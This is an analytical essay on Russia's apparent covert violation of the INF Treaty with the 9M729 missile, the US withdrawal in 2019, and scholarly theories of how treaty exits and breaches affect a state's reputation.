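In November 2018, more than four years after its accusation, the United States first publicly explained how Russia had tested the missile. Before then, independent analysts had to guess, and several suspected a lesser offence. Nikolai Sokov, in Arms Control Wonk's *Sokov on Russian Cruise Missiles*, thought the accusation probably stemmed from a test of a Kalibr from a launcher on land. Such a test would have broken the treaty if Russia had used the wrong sort of launcher, even without a plan to base the missile on land.

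Pavel Podvig likewise told The Moscow Times in February 2017 that Russia might have its own interpretation of the rules, and he was fairly confident that this was not "a blatant, deliberate violation". SIPRI's *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control* also suggested that the breach might be less clear-cut than the Americans claimed, because the treaty allowed some cruise missile tests on land.

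There were already reasons to doubt that this was a naval test gone wrong. The United States had collected its evidence over several tests, which a single mistake with a launcher would not explain. Gottemoeller had said in 2015 that the violation was not technical. The Congressional Research Service also found no public sign that Russian officials had offered this explanation in meetings with the Americans, although it would have been much less damaging than a deliberate breach.

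After the American statement of 2018, Podvig (2019) still considered it unclear in *Carelessly squandered* whether the missile violated the treaty, and blamed American secrecy for making the treaty impossible to save. Podvig also wrote that Moscow had answered the accusations with "non-specific lies". The complaint about secrecy is fair, since nobody outside the two governments can check whether Russia fired the same missile from both launchers. But Russia knew what it had fired from the fixed launcher and could have explained those flights in detail without exposing any American source.

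According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, most governments on both sides of the Atlantic and most independent experts agreed by January 2019 that Russia had violated the treaty. Britain's judgement is stronger evidence than the governments' eventual agreement. Ford recalls that Britain, which could see all the relevant American intelligence, agreed first. France and Germany held out much longer because they had seen less of the data and were reluctant to admit that the treaty had failed. They agreed when it was clear that the United States would leave regardless.

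### What the missiles fired at Ukraine can prove

New evidence emerged in October 2025, six years after the treaty ended, when Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine. His statement was the first confirmation that Russia had used the missile in combat. A senior Ukrainian official said Russia had launched it 23 times since August and twice in 2022, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). A military source told Reuters that a missile fired on 5 October had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

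That missile hit a house in Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv in western Ukraine. Balmforth (2026) reports in *Exclusive-Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* that Ukrainian prosecutors later gave the same distance. Photographs of debris from several western regions show pieces marked 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist at Middlebury College, thought the pieces appeared to come from a 9M729, and analysts at the defence intelligence company Janes called it highly likely. A law enforcement source said Russia had fired at least four more on 17 February 2026.

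The figure of 1,200 kilometres comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken. But Lapaiivka is more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory, so a missile launched from anywhere in Russia would have exceeded the treaty's old 500-kilometre limit. A missile launched from Belarus, which is much closer, would not have needed to exceed it, but neither Reuters report mentions such a launch.

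A long flight by the 9M729 in 2025 broke no treaty, since the INF Treaty had lapsed in August 2019. The flight is also not direct evidence of how far the missile could fly before then, because Russia was free after the lapse to enlarge the fuel tank, lighten the warhead or give the old designation to a new design. It also doesn't show what Russia fired from the fixed launcher at Kapustin Yar.

Hoffmann's figures make Russia's account much less plausible. A missile with enough fuel to fly 480 kilometres would need about two and a half times as much to fly 1,200, and by those figures the missile that Russia described in 2019 already had room for it. For its account to be true, Russia must have left most of the fuel space empty while the treaty applied and redesigned the missile afterwards. It is simpler to suppose that the 9M729 had the longer range all along, as the United States had said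 since 2014.

A fragment with a manufacturing date before August 2019, from a missile that had flown this far, would come much closer to proving a violation. Balmforth reports a serial number, 0274, but no date. Still, the flights in Ukraine, the missile's dimensions and Russia's change of story in 2017 make a violation very likely, even though the American flight data remain secret.

### The exit that Russia discussed and did not use

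Russia could have built the same missile lawfully by giving six months' notice of withdrawal under Article XV, and its officials had talked about withdrawing for years. *Did Rumsfeld Propose Changes to the 1987 INF Treaty?* (Lewis, 2005) quotes a Russian newspaper as reporting that Russian military experts discussed leaving in 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, but decided it would be unproductive. In 2000 Putin and several military leaders warned that Russia might leave the INF Treaty if the United States left the ABM Treaty, as Victor Mizin recounts in a 2018 article for the Carnegie Moscow Center. Russia remained in the INF Treaty after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

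The subject came up again when Sergei Ivanov met Donald Rumsfeld in January 2005. Later testimony suggests that Ivanov raised it, though Lewis wondered at the time whether Rumsfeld had, since some American supporters of missile defence also disliked the treaty. In *Under the Missile's Shadow*, Kofman (2018) quotes Frank Miller, an American with long experience of nuclear policy, as saying that Ivanov repeatedly suggested to Rumsfeld that the two countries renounce the treaty together. A joint exit would have spared Russia the blame for leaving alone. Washington had wanted the same arrangement for the ABM Treaty in 2001, but Putin refused.

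Putin defended international law in a speech in Munich on 10 February 2007, and within days Ivanov and the chief of the General Staff, Yury Baluyevsky, publicly called for Russia to leave the INF Treaty. Ivanov complained that countries such as China, Iran and Pakistan were acquiring missiles that Russia could not have, and he gave Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, much the same explanation that year. Baluyevsky also objected to the American missile defences planned for Poland and the Czech Republic.

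Gottemoeller (2007), who then ran a think tank in Moscow, responded in a Russian newspaper with *The INF Conundrum*. She accepted that Russia had every right to withdraw but argued that it should try other remedies first. It could negotiate an exception to extend the range of one existing missile, or invite other countries to join the ban. Russia did try to widen the treaty later in 2007, with American support, but no other country joined.

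The *Strategic Studies Quarterly* article *The INF Treaty* says that the Kremlin decided to violate the treaty covertly after this attempt failed. That order does not fit the American timeline very well, because in that timeline Russia was developing the missile by the mid-2000s. The failure may have influenced the decision to start flight tests in 2008, but the project already existed while Russian officials were discussing an exit.

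The treaty allowed research and development short of manufacture and flight tests, as Ford notes in describing later American work, so the early development of the 9M729 could have been legal. Russia may have begun the missile to have it ready when the treaty ended, then continued when the treaty stayed in force. No published Russian document confirms this, but it would explain why Russia talked openly of leaving the treaty while secretly developing the missile.

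Russia's military reason for wanting such a missile is clearer. Kofman explains that the United States had a large arsenal of long-range cruise missiles on ships, which the treaty did not restrict, and had used them repeatedly in wars. Russia's shipyards could not build a comparable fleet. One army brigade with cruise missiles could match the firepower of six Russian frigates or corvettes against land targets, at lower cost and with a better chance of surviving an attack. But this was also a reason to withdraw from the treaty, so it cannot explain why Russia developed the missile in secret.

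### Why keep it secret?

ODNI believes that Moscow's objective was to keep the United States constrained while Russia "quietly built and deployed" illegal missiles. The treaty benefited Russia by keeping American missiles out of Europe, where they would be minutes from Russian cities. Russia would have lost that protection by withdrawing, but could keep it as long as its violation stayed hidden. This explains why Russia disguised the tests.

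The American explanation is still an inference about motive, and it rests on a danger that was not immediate. Kofman wrote in 2018 that comparable American missiles were years or decades away and doubted that European allies would be eager to host them. Russia would probably have had a long head start even if it had withdrawn openly. But a Russian planner who remembered the American missiles of the 1980s might have thought a distant risk worth avoiding.

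SLDinfo's *Moscow and INF* suggests a different motive. It describes a "soft exit", in which Russia violates a treaty it dislikes until the other side withdraws and takes the blame, so that America's allies resist strong measures against Russia. Kofman also thinks that Moscow always intended Washington to take the blame. This conflicts with the official American reading, in which Russia wanted the United States to stay in the treaty. The disguised tests fit the official reading better, since a government trying to provoke a withdrawal would want its violation noticed. Shifting the blame makes more sense as a motive after 2014, when Russia deployed the missile despite knowing that the Americans had found it.

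Mizin thought a deliberate violation unlikely and suspected brinkmanship, an attempt to make Washington more flexible about missile defence. But a bargaining chip has to be visible, and Russia denied having the missile until November 2017. Even in January 2019 it offered only to show the missile, not to give it up, in return for a look at an American missile defence site in Romania, which it accused of breaking the treaty.

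Russia may also have had a legal argument for its tests. Mizin reports, without naming a source, that at talks in December 2017 the Russians defended the tests by citing the exception for fixed launchers. That exception applied only to missiles not meant for use on land, and Russia was by then describing the 9M729 as a ground-launched army missile. The defence could work only if the long flights involved some other missile, which is disputed. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim of a 480-kilometre range, because a missile that could not fly 500 kilometres would not have needed the exception.

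Alternatively, nobody in Moscow may have been paying enough attention to the law. Podvig told The Moscow Times that legal oversight had never been a strength of the Russian military. Krepon compared the missile with the Krasnoyarsk radar in Arms Control Wonk and put more weight on resentment. The Soviet General Staff had thought that Gorbachev gave away too much in the INF Treaty, and Krepon guessed that its Russian successors wanted the missiles it had eliminated back and that Putin agreed. Krepon called this speculative, but it fits what Russian military leaders were saying in public by 2007.

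Carelessness could plausibly explain the early years. Novator was developing several similar missiles, senior officials expected or wanted the treaty to end, and a project could have moved from permitted research into forbidden testing without anyone formally deciding to cheat. This explanation is less convincing if the pattern of launchers and distances was a disguise, because a disguise takes planning. It also cannot explain what Russia did after July 2014, when Obama raised the matter with Putin in a letter. Russia could then have stopped the programme, admitted a mistake or given six months' notice of withdrawal. Instead it completed the flight tests, deployed the missile in 2016 and insisted in 2017 that it remained committed to the treaty.

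## Should the American exit from the INF Treaty count against the United States?

The United States had a better reason to leave the INF Treaty than the ABM Treaty, because Russia had very likely been violating the INF Treaty for about ten years. If the United States left only because Russia cheated, its exit gives states that keep their agreements little reason to worry. But Trump also complained about China, which had never joined the treaty and so could not have broken it, and Russia accused the United States of violating it too.

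### From a research programme to a missile test

On 8 December 2017, the thirtieth anniversary of the treaty's signing, the Trump administration announced a plan to bring Russia back into compliance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration would keep negotiating, put economic pressure on the organizations behind the 9M729, and start research on a conventional, ground-launched, intermediate-range American missile. The research would stay within the treaty's limits, and the administration promised to end both the research and the economic pressure if Russia complied. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a formal programme to develop such a missile.

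A senior State Department official, Thomas Shannon, told a Russian newspaper that the administration valued the treaty as a pillar of international security. Trump changed course within a year, telling reporters at a Nevada airport on 20 October 2018 that the United States would "terminate the agreement" (The American Presidency Project, *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters in Elko, Nevada*, 2018). Reif (2018) writes in *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty* that the decision seems to have come together quickly and that it showed the influence of Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, a longtime critic of the treaty. Bolton had warned Russia of a deadline over the ABM Treaty in 2001, and in Moscow three days after Trump's announcement, he compared the new decision with the ABM exit.

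The European Union, Germany and Japan criticized the announcement. Trump then consulted Chancellor Angela Merkel and other allies and put off the next step, as Fortune (2019) reported. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply, during which the United States would not test, produce or deploy any banned missile.

American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 15 January 2019. The Americans rejected Russia's offer to show the 9M729 in return for a look at the American missile defence site in Romania, and said Russia had to destroy the missile. On 2 February the United States suspended the treaty and gave notice of withdrawal.

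In *A Forced Decision*, Huntsman (2019), the American ambassador in Moscow, wrote that Washington could still revoke its notice of withdrawal if Russia complied. In March, however, American defence officials announced that they would test two missiles once the treaty ended. It ended on 2 August, and on 18 August the United States fired a Tomahawk cruise missile, normally launched from ships, from land. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Tests Ground-Launched Cruise Missile*, the missile flew more than 500 kilometres, which the treaty would have prohibited.

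### The exit as a remedy for Russia's breach

The United States based its suspension of the treaty on Russia's material breach and its withdrawal on Article XV. The suspension was lawful only if Russia had broken the treaty, while the withdrawal required only a good-faith American decision. If the 9M729 missile had been as short-ranged as Russia claimed, the suspension would have been wrongful, but the withdrawal could still have been valid.

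Since the evidence of a violation is strong, both steps were very probably lawful. The suspension also made little difference to American testing, because the first test of its kind was the launch on 18 August, and by then the treaty would have expired under Article XV.

The United States also did not rush to withdraw. Huntsman counted more than thirty approaches to Russian officials since 2013, under two presidents, and six meetings of technical experts. That shows persistence, though not what the United States offered. The treaty had its own forum for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission. The United States did not call a meeting of the commission over the missile until October 2016, more than three years after first complaining to Russia. The commission met that November and again in December 2017 without result.

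The legal case also predated Trump's announcement. In the defence act for 2019, which became law in August 2018, Congress stated its view that Russia's missile was a material breach of the treaty and entitled the United States to suspend it. This counts against the suspicion that the administration found its legal argument after deciding to leave.

NATO gave the exit strong public support. In December 2018, the *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement* endorsed the finding that Russia was in material breach and said that the United States had fully complied with the treaty since it entered into force. NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2019) backed the American suspension and notice of withdrawal and said that Russia would bear "sole responsibility" for the treaty's end unless it destroyed the missiles.

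These statements are better evidence that Russia breached the treaty than that leaving it was wise. Several of the same governments had opposed withdrawal in October, and by December they could choose only between supporting Washington and dividing the alliance in public. Merkel's remarks in Munich the following February were probably closer to what many of them thought. She called the treaty's collapse "really bad news" but also "unavoidable" after years of Russian violations, according to *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019). She also complained that the United States and Russia had cancelled a treaty designed for Europe and left the Europeans "sitting there".

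### The exit as a choice

Russia's breach did not oblige the United States to leave. Reagan's government had stayed in the ABM Treaty despite the Krasnoyarsk radar, and eventually got the radar removed. Critics of Trump's decision told Reif that leaving would free Russia from every limit on the missiles it had built illegally.

The clearest sign of another motive was what American officials said about China. Trump said in Nevada that it was unacceptable for the United States to observe the treaty "if Russia is doing it and if China is doing it", and that he would develop the missiles unless both countries agreed to give them up. Bolton called the treaty "outmoded" and said that other countries were ignoring it. The formal notice of February 2019 mentioned only Russia's violation, which was a much safer legal basis for withdrawal because China had no obligation to observe the treaty.

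The United States had other ways to respond to China's missiles. General Paul Selva, the second most senior American military officer, said that the country did not need new ground-based missiles to strike China because missiles on ships and aircraft could already reach the same targets. The Arms Control Association's *Trump's Counterproductive Decision to "Terminate" the INF Treaty* cites Selva in arguing against withdrawal. *Treaty Withdrawal Accelerates Missile Debate* (Reif, 2019), however, reports that supporters of the new missiles thought they would be most useful in Asia. The administration's main official reason for leaving was still Russia.

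Russia never destroyed the 9M729, so nobody can be sure whether the United States would have stayed in the treaty if it had. The plan of December 2017 and the notice of February 2019 both implied that the United States would have stayed. Bolton's complaints suggest otherwise, because Russian compliance would have done nothing about China.

The administration had also not tried every option. Reif found it unclear which parts of the 2017 plan the administration had carried out, or whether it had ever given Russia a concrete proposal for settling the dispute. At Geneva, it could have offered to show Russia the site in Romania while still insisting that Russia destroy the 9M729.

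The United States probably had time to try negotiating again before it withdrew. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, told the Senate in early 2017 that Russia's violation would not give it a "significant military advantage", which is hard to reconcile with the later claim that the violation had jeopardized America's supreme interests. But Mattis also warned that an unanswered violation could undermine other arms control agreements, and by October 2018 he called the situation "untenable". Russia had also long denied the violation, which left the Americans little to negotiate over.

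The preparations before the exit should count for very little against the United States. The research was legal and public, and Russia could have stopped it by complying with the treaty. Nor is secret work needed to explain a test only 16 days after the treaty ended. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained*, the Pentagon had simply combined an existing missile with an existing launcher, apparently by bolting the launcher to a trailer. The federation thought the test was mainly political, and Reif reports that the Pentagon did not plan to field this system.

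The China motive is more troubling for a future partner, because a government that keeps its own promises could still lose a treaty over what a third country builds. Still, Russia's breach makes the INF exit weaker evidence of unreliability than the ABM exit, when the United States left without accusing Russia of any violation. Washington also left some remedies untried, which counts somewhat against it, mainly as a sign that some officials were content to see the treaty end.

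### Did the United States break the treaty too?

This judgement assumes that the United States itself complied with the treaty. Russia accused it of three violations. The Pentagon reviewed the programmes concerned and found no violation, but a government's finding about its own compliance is limited evidence, and so is NATO's finding about its leading member.

The first charge concerned target missiles, which the United States fired to simulate incoming missiles when testing its missile defences. One of these, the Hera, used engines from retired Minuteman II long-range missiles and flew about 1,000 kilometres. Russia argued that such rockets had much the same characteristics as the banned missiles.

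The treaty's text does not support Russia's charge that American target missiles violated it. The treaty banned missiles that a party had tested or deployed to deliver weapons. The United States replied that the targets had never carried warheads and that the treaty expressly allowed older rocket stages for research. Russia also objected that some targets might contain guidance parts from Pershing missiles, which the treaty had eliminated, but the treaty let each side remove and reuse those parts.

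Armed drones are a harder case because the treaty's ban, read literally, covers some American ones. It prohibited ground-launched cruise missiles that deliver weapons over the banned ranges, and it defined a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that the United States had been in breach since it began testing combat drones in 1999 (Behles 2019, *Russia Announces Suspension of Nuclear Arms Control Treaty with the U.S*.).

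The Congressional Research Service suggests that a drone is not really unmanned, because a pilot controls it from the ground. That argument is weak, since nobody is on board. Its better argument is that a cruise missile destroys itself when it strikes, while a drone releases its weapons, flies home and lands like an aircraft. American officials said that the treaty did not restrict reusable vehicles of this kind. This is the more sensible reading of a treaty about missiles, but the treaty's definition of a cruise missile did not mention reuse, and the negotiators would have avoided this dispute if they had added it in 1987.

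Russia's most serious charge concerned the Mk-41, a launcher that American warships use for both defensive interceptors and Tomahawks. The United States began operating a land-based version in Romania in May 2016 and planned another in Poland. Russia said these launchers could fire Tomahawks at targets on its territory. Washington answered that the land-based version lacked the necessary software, fire-control hardware and other equipment.

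The Federation of American Scientists sides with the United States on the legal point. Under the treaty, a launcher became illegal only after it had launched a banned missile from the ground, and no Mk-41 did so while the treaty was in force. The August 2019 test showed that a land-based Mk-41 could fire a Tomahawk, and Putin said the violation was now "evident, and impossible to dispute". But the tested launcher had a different configuration from those in Romania, and the launch came after the treaty had ended.

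Russia's worry was still reasonable, because it had to rely on an American promise about the equipment inside the Mk-41. Earlier arms control agreements had required similar weapons with different purposes to look different, so that the other side could tell them apart, but the INF Treaty did not require this for the Mk-41. The federation argues that some openness would have helped, although it suspects that Putin objected to missile defences in Europe regardless of what they could fire.

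None of Russia's three charges shows a clear American violation. They also look partly like a response to the American accusation of 2014, because Russia pressed them harder afterward, though the two governments had already argued about target missiles in 2001. Even if the drones did violate the treaty, the United States tested and used them openly and defended its reading of the text, so the violation would damage its compliance record but would not be covert.

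### Missiles after the treaty

On 5 August 2019, three days after the treaty ended, Putin promised that Russia would not deploy intermediate-range missiles on land in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said it was "not credible" to offer a moratorium in place of a legal ban. Russia already had the 9M729 in service, and Hoffmann argued in The Insider that this made the promise worthless from the start.

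Putin tried to answer the objection in October 2020 by proposing inspections. NATO could check that Russia had no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, and Russia could check the Mk-41 launchers in Romania and Poland. Pavel Podvig told The Moscow Times that Washington could have taken up Russia's offer that year. Doing so might at least have settled the argument over the launchers, but inspections in Kaliningrad would not have covered 9M729s elsewhere in Russia. In January 2022 the United States said it was willing to discuss limits on such missiles. It left the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025).

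In November 2024 Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, at Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with its moratorium on deploying such weapons. On 1 August 2025 Putin said that Russia had begun serial production of the missile. Three days later the foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, blaming American deployments in Europe and the Asia-Pacific (TASS, *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium*).

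The complaint had some basis in Asia. The US Army had taken its Typhon launcher to the Philippines for exercises in April 2024 and to Australia in July 2025. Typhon uses a version of the Mk-41 and fires Tomahawks, so the INF Treaty would have prohibited it. The complaint had less basis in Europe. The US Navy had brought a related launcher to the Danish island of Bornholm for an exercise in 2023, but as of September 2025 the Navy had never fired a Tomahawk from that model. Russia ended Putin's promise everywhere, although the original promise applied region by region.

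The United States gained no head start in ground-launched missiles of this range by leaving the treaty openly. More than four and a half years passed between the end of the treaty and Typhon's visit to the Philippines. Russia had deployed the 9M729 in 2016, so its covert violation gave it a head start of about seven years.

Most of the American deployments have been in Asia. In July 2024 the Biden administration announced plans to station Typhon in Germany temporarily, but the second Trump administration has effectively shelved them while withdrawing troops, according to Höller (2026) in *German defense minister laments long-range strike 'gap' caused by planned US drawdown*. Gomez (2026) reported in *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China's alarm* that the United States was preparing in February 2026 to send more launchers there. Typhon also went to a Japanese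 base on Kyushu in June 2026. The Insider's *Russia demands removal of of U.S. Typhon missile systems from Japan* (2026) notes that Typhon's Tomahawks could reach much of China's eastern coast from southern Japan. Russia sent Japan a formal protest in September, and Japanese officials said that the launchers would go into storage at an American facility in Japan.

This pattern suggests that China mattered more to the American exit than the formal notice indicated. But the pattern is imperfect evidence of what Trump's officials wanted in 2018, because later governments chose the sites and had to find allies willing to accept the missiles.

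## What does an exit or a hidden breach reveal about a state?

When a government leaves a treaty or secretly violates one, its partners want to know what it will do next time, but they cannot tell from the act alone. A government may leave because the treaty no longer protects it, even if it takes its promises seriously, or because it is willing to cheat but expects to be caught. Lawyers and political scientists disagree about how much such acts reveal, and some doubt that past conduct is useful evidence at all.

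### Leaving when cheating was possible

Governments often cannot detect treaty breaches and can do little about those they detect, so it is not obvious why a government would announce its withdrawal when it could stay and cheat. Helfer suggests that a government that leaves openly and explains itself may be showing that it intends to "play by the rules" of later treaties too. If so, leaving may do little harm to its reputation for obeying the law.

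Leaving a treaty openly is evidence of honesty only if the state could have cheated instead. The United States could hardly have built a national missile defence in secret, with silos in Alaska and a test programme that Congress paid for. Its openness in leaving the ABM Treaty is therefore weak evidence of its honesty. The INF Treaty is a better test because a missile on a truck is easier to hide, as Russia showed. The United States wanted missiles of the same kind but kept its work within the treaty's limits until the treaty ended.

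Helfer also thinks that some exits are as damaging as breaches. A state that leaves or refuses to join many treaties will look uncooperative, which will hurt its reputation about as much as repeated violations would. A single exit can also do more lasting harm than the breach of one commitment if it ends a broad set of obligations. The US exit from the ABM Treaty fits this description fairly well, since it ended all of the treaty's rules, while the Soviet Union broke only one of them at Krasnoyarsk.

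The timing of an exit also matters, because a state may wait until its partners have done their part and leave before doing its own. For example, a country could sign an investment treaty, attract foreign factories, then withdraw and seize them. Many investment treaties therefore forbid withdrawal for the first ten years and protect existing investments after a withdrawal. North Korea's exit from the NPT in 2003 was opportunistic in a similar way, since the United States accused it of having violated the treaty for years before it left. Neither American exit fits this pattern, because each time the United States withdrew about thirty years after signing the treaty it left.

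Helfer judges withdrawal less harshly when circumstances have changed in a way the parties did not foresee. In 2005 the United States left a protocol that let the International Court of Justice hear disputes about foreigners' right to contact their consulates. An American official said that the court had interpreted the underlying convention in an unexpected way, and promised that the United States would still observe the convention and comply with the judgments already made against it. Helfer sees these statements as an attempt to limit the damage to the country's reputation. The promise to comply with past judgments is the most persuasive part because it placed a burden on the United States.

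### Exit as part of the bargain

If the parties negotiated a right to leave, a state that uses it may simply be exercising an option it made concessions to get. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, develop this idea for escape clauses in trade agreements, which let a country temporarily suspend a promise without breaking or ending the agreement. In their model, two governments first bargain over the penalty for using the clause and then trade over many rounds. In any round, an unexpected shock, such as a surge of cheap imports, may make a government's voters and companies demand protection.

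The penalty has to be moderate for the clause to work. If it is too high, a government under severe pressure will abandon the agreement altogether, and if it is too low, governments will use the clause so often that the agreement will achieve little. With a moderate penalty, a government accepts the penalty, protects its industry for a time and then returns to the agreement with its reputation intact. Its partner may need the same clause later, so it does not retaliate.

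The model does not apply neatly to arms control. Rosendorff and Milner point out that the SALT agreements, the American and Soviet arms accords of the 1970s, had no escape clause of this kind. Article XV of the ABM Treaty, which came out of the same talks, let a party leave for good. A state that has left for good cannot show that it means to resume compliance, as a country does when it accepts a penalty for a temporary escape.

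Their warning about easy escapes does apply here. A state that leaves under Article XV has to wait six months, give its reasons and accept that the other side will no longer be bound. These conditions did little harm to the United States. In 2002 Russia was too short of money to build a large missile defence of its own, and by 2019 it already had the missile that the INF Treaty prohibited. When leaving has so few drawbacks, one would expect a state with changing military plans to use the clause.

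Negotiators seem to choose exit terms deliberately. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), as reported in Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*, found that 60 percent of a random sample of 142 treaties had a withdrawal clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The most common clauses required twelve or six months' notice. Most of the sampled treaties were bilateral, so the proportions may differ for agreements with more parties.

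Withdrawal clauses can make states more willing to join a treaty and to accept stricter limits. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes them as insurance in case other members leave or conditions change, and cites Koremenos and Nau for the view that a long notice period makes these clauses safer for the other members. But easy exits have a downside even if nobody uses them because, as Helfer notes, a state that fears its partners will leave has less reason to invest in complying.

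Brewster (2013) argues in *Pricing Compliance* that if a treaty's remedy for a breach costs a state less than it gains from the breach, other governments may come to see the remedy as a price. A state that breaks the rule and pays can then still look cooperative. Brewster's examples come from trade and investment, but the distinction is useful here. The United States left the ABM Treaty through the treaty's own withdrawal procedure, while Russia broke the INF Treaty's ban on the 9M729 missile without using the procedure for withdrawal.

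These are good reasons not to call a lawful exit a betrayal, but a partner cannot infer from them how long the next agreement will last. A partner that needs a lasting agreement would still want to know how often the state has withdrawn from treaties, just as a landlord who needs a tenant for ten years would ask how often an applicant has moved, even if the applicant is honest and always gives proper notice.

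### How much will a state give up to keep its word?

*Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2006) assumes that states are selfish and do not care about law for its own sake. A state that complies with an obligation gives up whatever it could have gained by breaking it. The paper defines a state's reputation as other governments' estimate of how much the state will give up before it breaks its word. Governments expect a state with a good reputation to give up more than a state with a bad one.

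Other governments learn about a state's reliability only when it does something they didn't expect. If Iceland and Lesotho promised not to invade each other, keeping the promise wouldn't improve either one's reputation, because neither was going to invade anyway. A country in a civil war may fail to enforce an environmental treaty where the fighting is, but this doesn't hurt its reputation, because nobody expected it to send inspectors there. A state's conduct shows whether it is reliable only when complying is hard enough that an unreliable state would break the treaty, but not so hard that a reliable state would break it too.

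On this theory, the Krasnoyarsk radar revealed more than its small military effect suggests, because Soviet leaders broke the treaty for what seems to have been a fairly small saving. Russia had more to gain from the 9M729, which gave it firepower that its shipyards could not supply, so even a state with a better reputation might have been tempted.

A lawful exit is not a breach, so it should not affect this kind of reputation. But an exit, like a breach, can indicate how much disadvantage a state will accept before it abandons a treaty. The United States left the ABM Treaty when, according to critics in the Senate, the defences it prohibited were still far from ready. If the critics were right, staying a few more years would have done the United States little harm, and leaving suggests a weak attachment to the treaty. Bush's officials thought the limits on testing were already holding them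 back, so they would have judged the harm to be greater.

Guzman's theory also implies that past conduct may matter less than people think, because any state will break a promise if it gains enough by doing so, whatever its history. The political scientist Daryl Press goes further in writing about military threats. He argues that leaders judge whether an enemy will act by its present power and interests, and give little weight to whether it kept its word before. *Damaged Relations* (2023) rejects a similar view of treaties after measuring how other governments reacted to withdrawals. On that view, a withdrawal merely reflects a change in power or domestic politics that had already weakened cooperation, so the withdrawal itself should have no further effect.

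Press is right that a treaty partner should look first at a state's interests. But a military threat concerns what a state will do openly in a crisis, while a treaty partner has to predict years of conduct, some of it hidden. Interests help predict when a state will be tempted, but they are a weaker guide to how it will respond. The United States and Russia both wanted land-based missiles that the INF Treaty prohibited, but only Russia is known to have flight-tested and deployed one while the treaty was in force.

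A defender of Press could fairly answer that the United States needed such missiles less, because it had so many on ships and aircraft, and that it would have struggled to hide a programme funded by Congress. But a partner benefits as much from a state's inability to cheat as from its honesty, and the state's record will reflect both.

Guzman's simple model also assumes that other governments know what a state stands to gain from a breach, but usually they have to guess. American officials and outside analysts, for example, still disagree about why Russia built the 9M729 in secret. The less a partner knows about a state's interests, the more it has to rely on the state's conduct, which is partly evidence of those interests.

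### Does a breach make a state look dangerous?

Guzman had earlier doubted that international law would much affect arms agreements. A state that breaks its word may find later treaties harder to obtain, but this is a small penalty when its security is at stake. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, replies that the penalty is larger because other governments conclude that the violator is dangerous as well as unreliable. They may form alliances against it, build up their own forces or stop giving it informal help.

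Blandford argues that a treaty draws a clear line, and a state that crosses it shows that the restraints it accepted do not hold it back. The line also makes it easier for other governments to agree that something is wrong and to respond together. Blandford does not claim that governments care about illegality for its own sake. On this argument, a missile should cause less alarm if a state builds it after lawfully leaving a treaty than if it builds the same missile in violation of one.

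That is plausible, but the difference may not last. Putin's later complaints about the ABM exit were mostly about the American interceptors that followed it, which he called a threat even though the United States had withdrawn lawfully. Blandford accepts that weapons are alarming in themselves, and a rival may care more about them than about how the treaty ended.

### One reputation or several?

It is also unclear how far a partner should generalize from one treaty to another. Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that a state has several reputations, because it often keeps some kinds of agreement much better than others. They compare such a state to a teenager you have known for years who botches the website you hired him to build. You would not let him teach your daughter programming, but you might still trust him to look after your house.

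One theory holds that a breach should lower trust in another agreement only if complying with both gets harder or easier for the same reasons, and the state values the other agreement no more than the one it broke. For example, a recession may push a government to break a trade agreement without affecting its arms treaties. A state that abandons an agreement it values highly will presumably abandon ones it values less, but abandoning an agreement it values little doesn't show that it would abandon ones it values more.

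The United States left both treaties after new military technology and other countries' arsenals had made them more burdensome. Its exits are therefore relevant to any agreement exposed to the same pressures, which could include one on AI, but they are weak evidence of whether it will repay its debts.

The condition about value applies less well to a covert violation. Downs and Jones reason that a state will accept greater burdens to preserve an agreement that benefits it. A state that cheats in secret expects to keep those benefits. If American intelligence is right, Russia hid the 9M729 because it valued the limits that the INF Treaty placed on the United States. A valuable treaty can discourage a state from leaving openly while making secret cheating more attractive.

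Downs and Jones also draw on the economist Joel Sobel, who showed that a player can build a good reputation when little is at stake and exploit it when the stakes are high. A long record of keeping easy promises is therefore weak evidence that a state will keep a hard one. Guzman's example of Iceland and Lesotho leads to the same conclusion.

Guzman accepts that states may have several reputations but denies that this makes reputation unimportant. A state with a good reputation in trade still has a reason to protect it. In a later book, he argues that a breach also affects a state's reputation in other areas, though less strongly. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, replies that a breach in one area can even make compliance in another more likely. For example, a newly elected Green government may break a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules, but comply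 with environmental treaties better than its predecessor did.

A state's reason for breaching or leaving a treaty matters as much as the treaty's subject. A government that leaves an arms treaty because it distrusts arms control in general is unlikely to be a reliable partner in the next one, but one that leaves because its partner cheated may be.

### The state's reputation or the government's?

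Brewster also asks who a reputation belongs to. Theorists usually treat a state as a single, long-lived actor, but governments make the decisions, and most expect to leave office fairly soon. A government with two years left has little reason to protect a reputation that will mainly benefit its successors. If other countries expect the next government to behave differently, the damage from a breach is also smaller and easier to repair.

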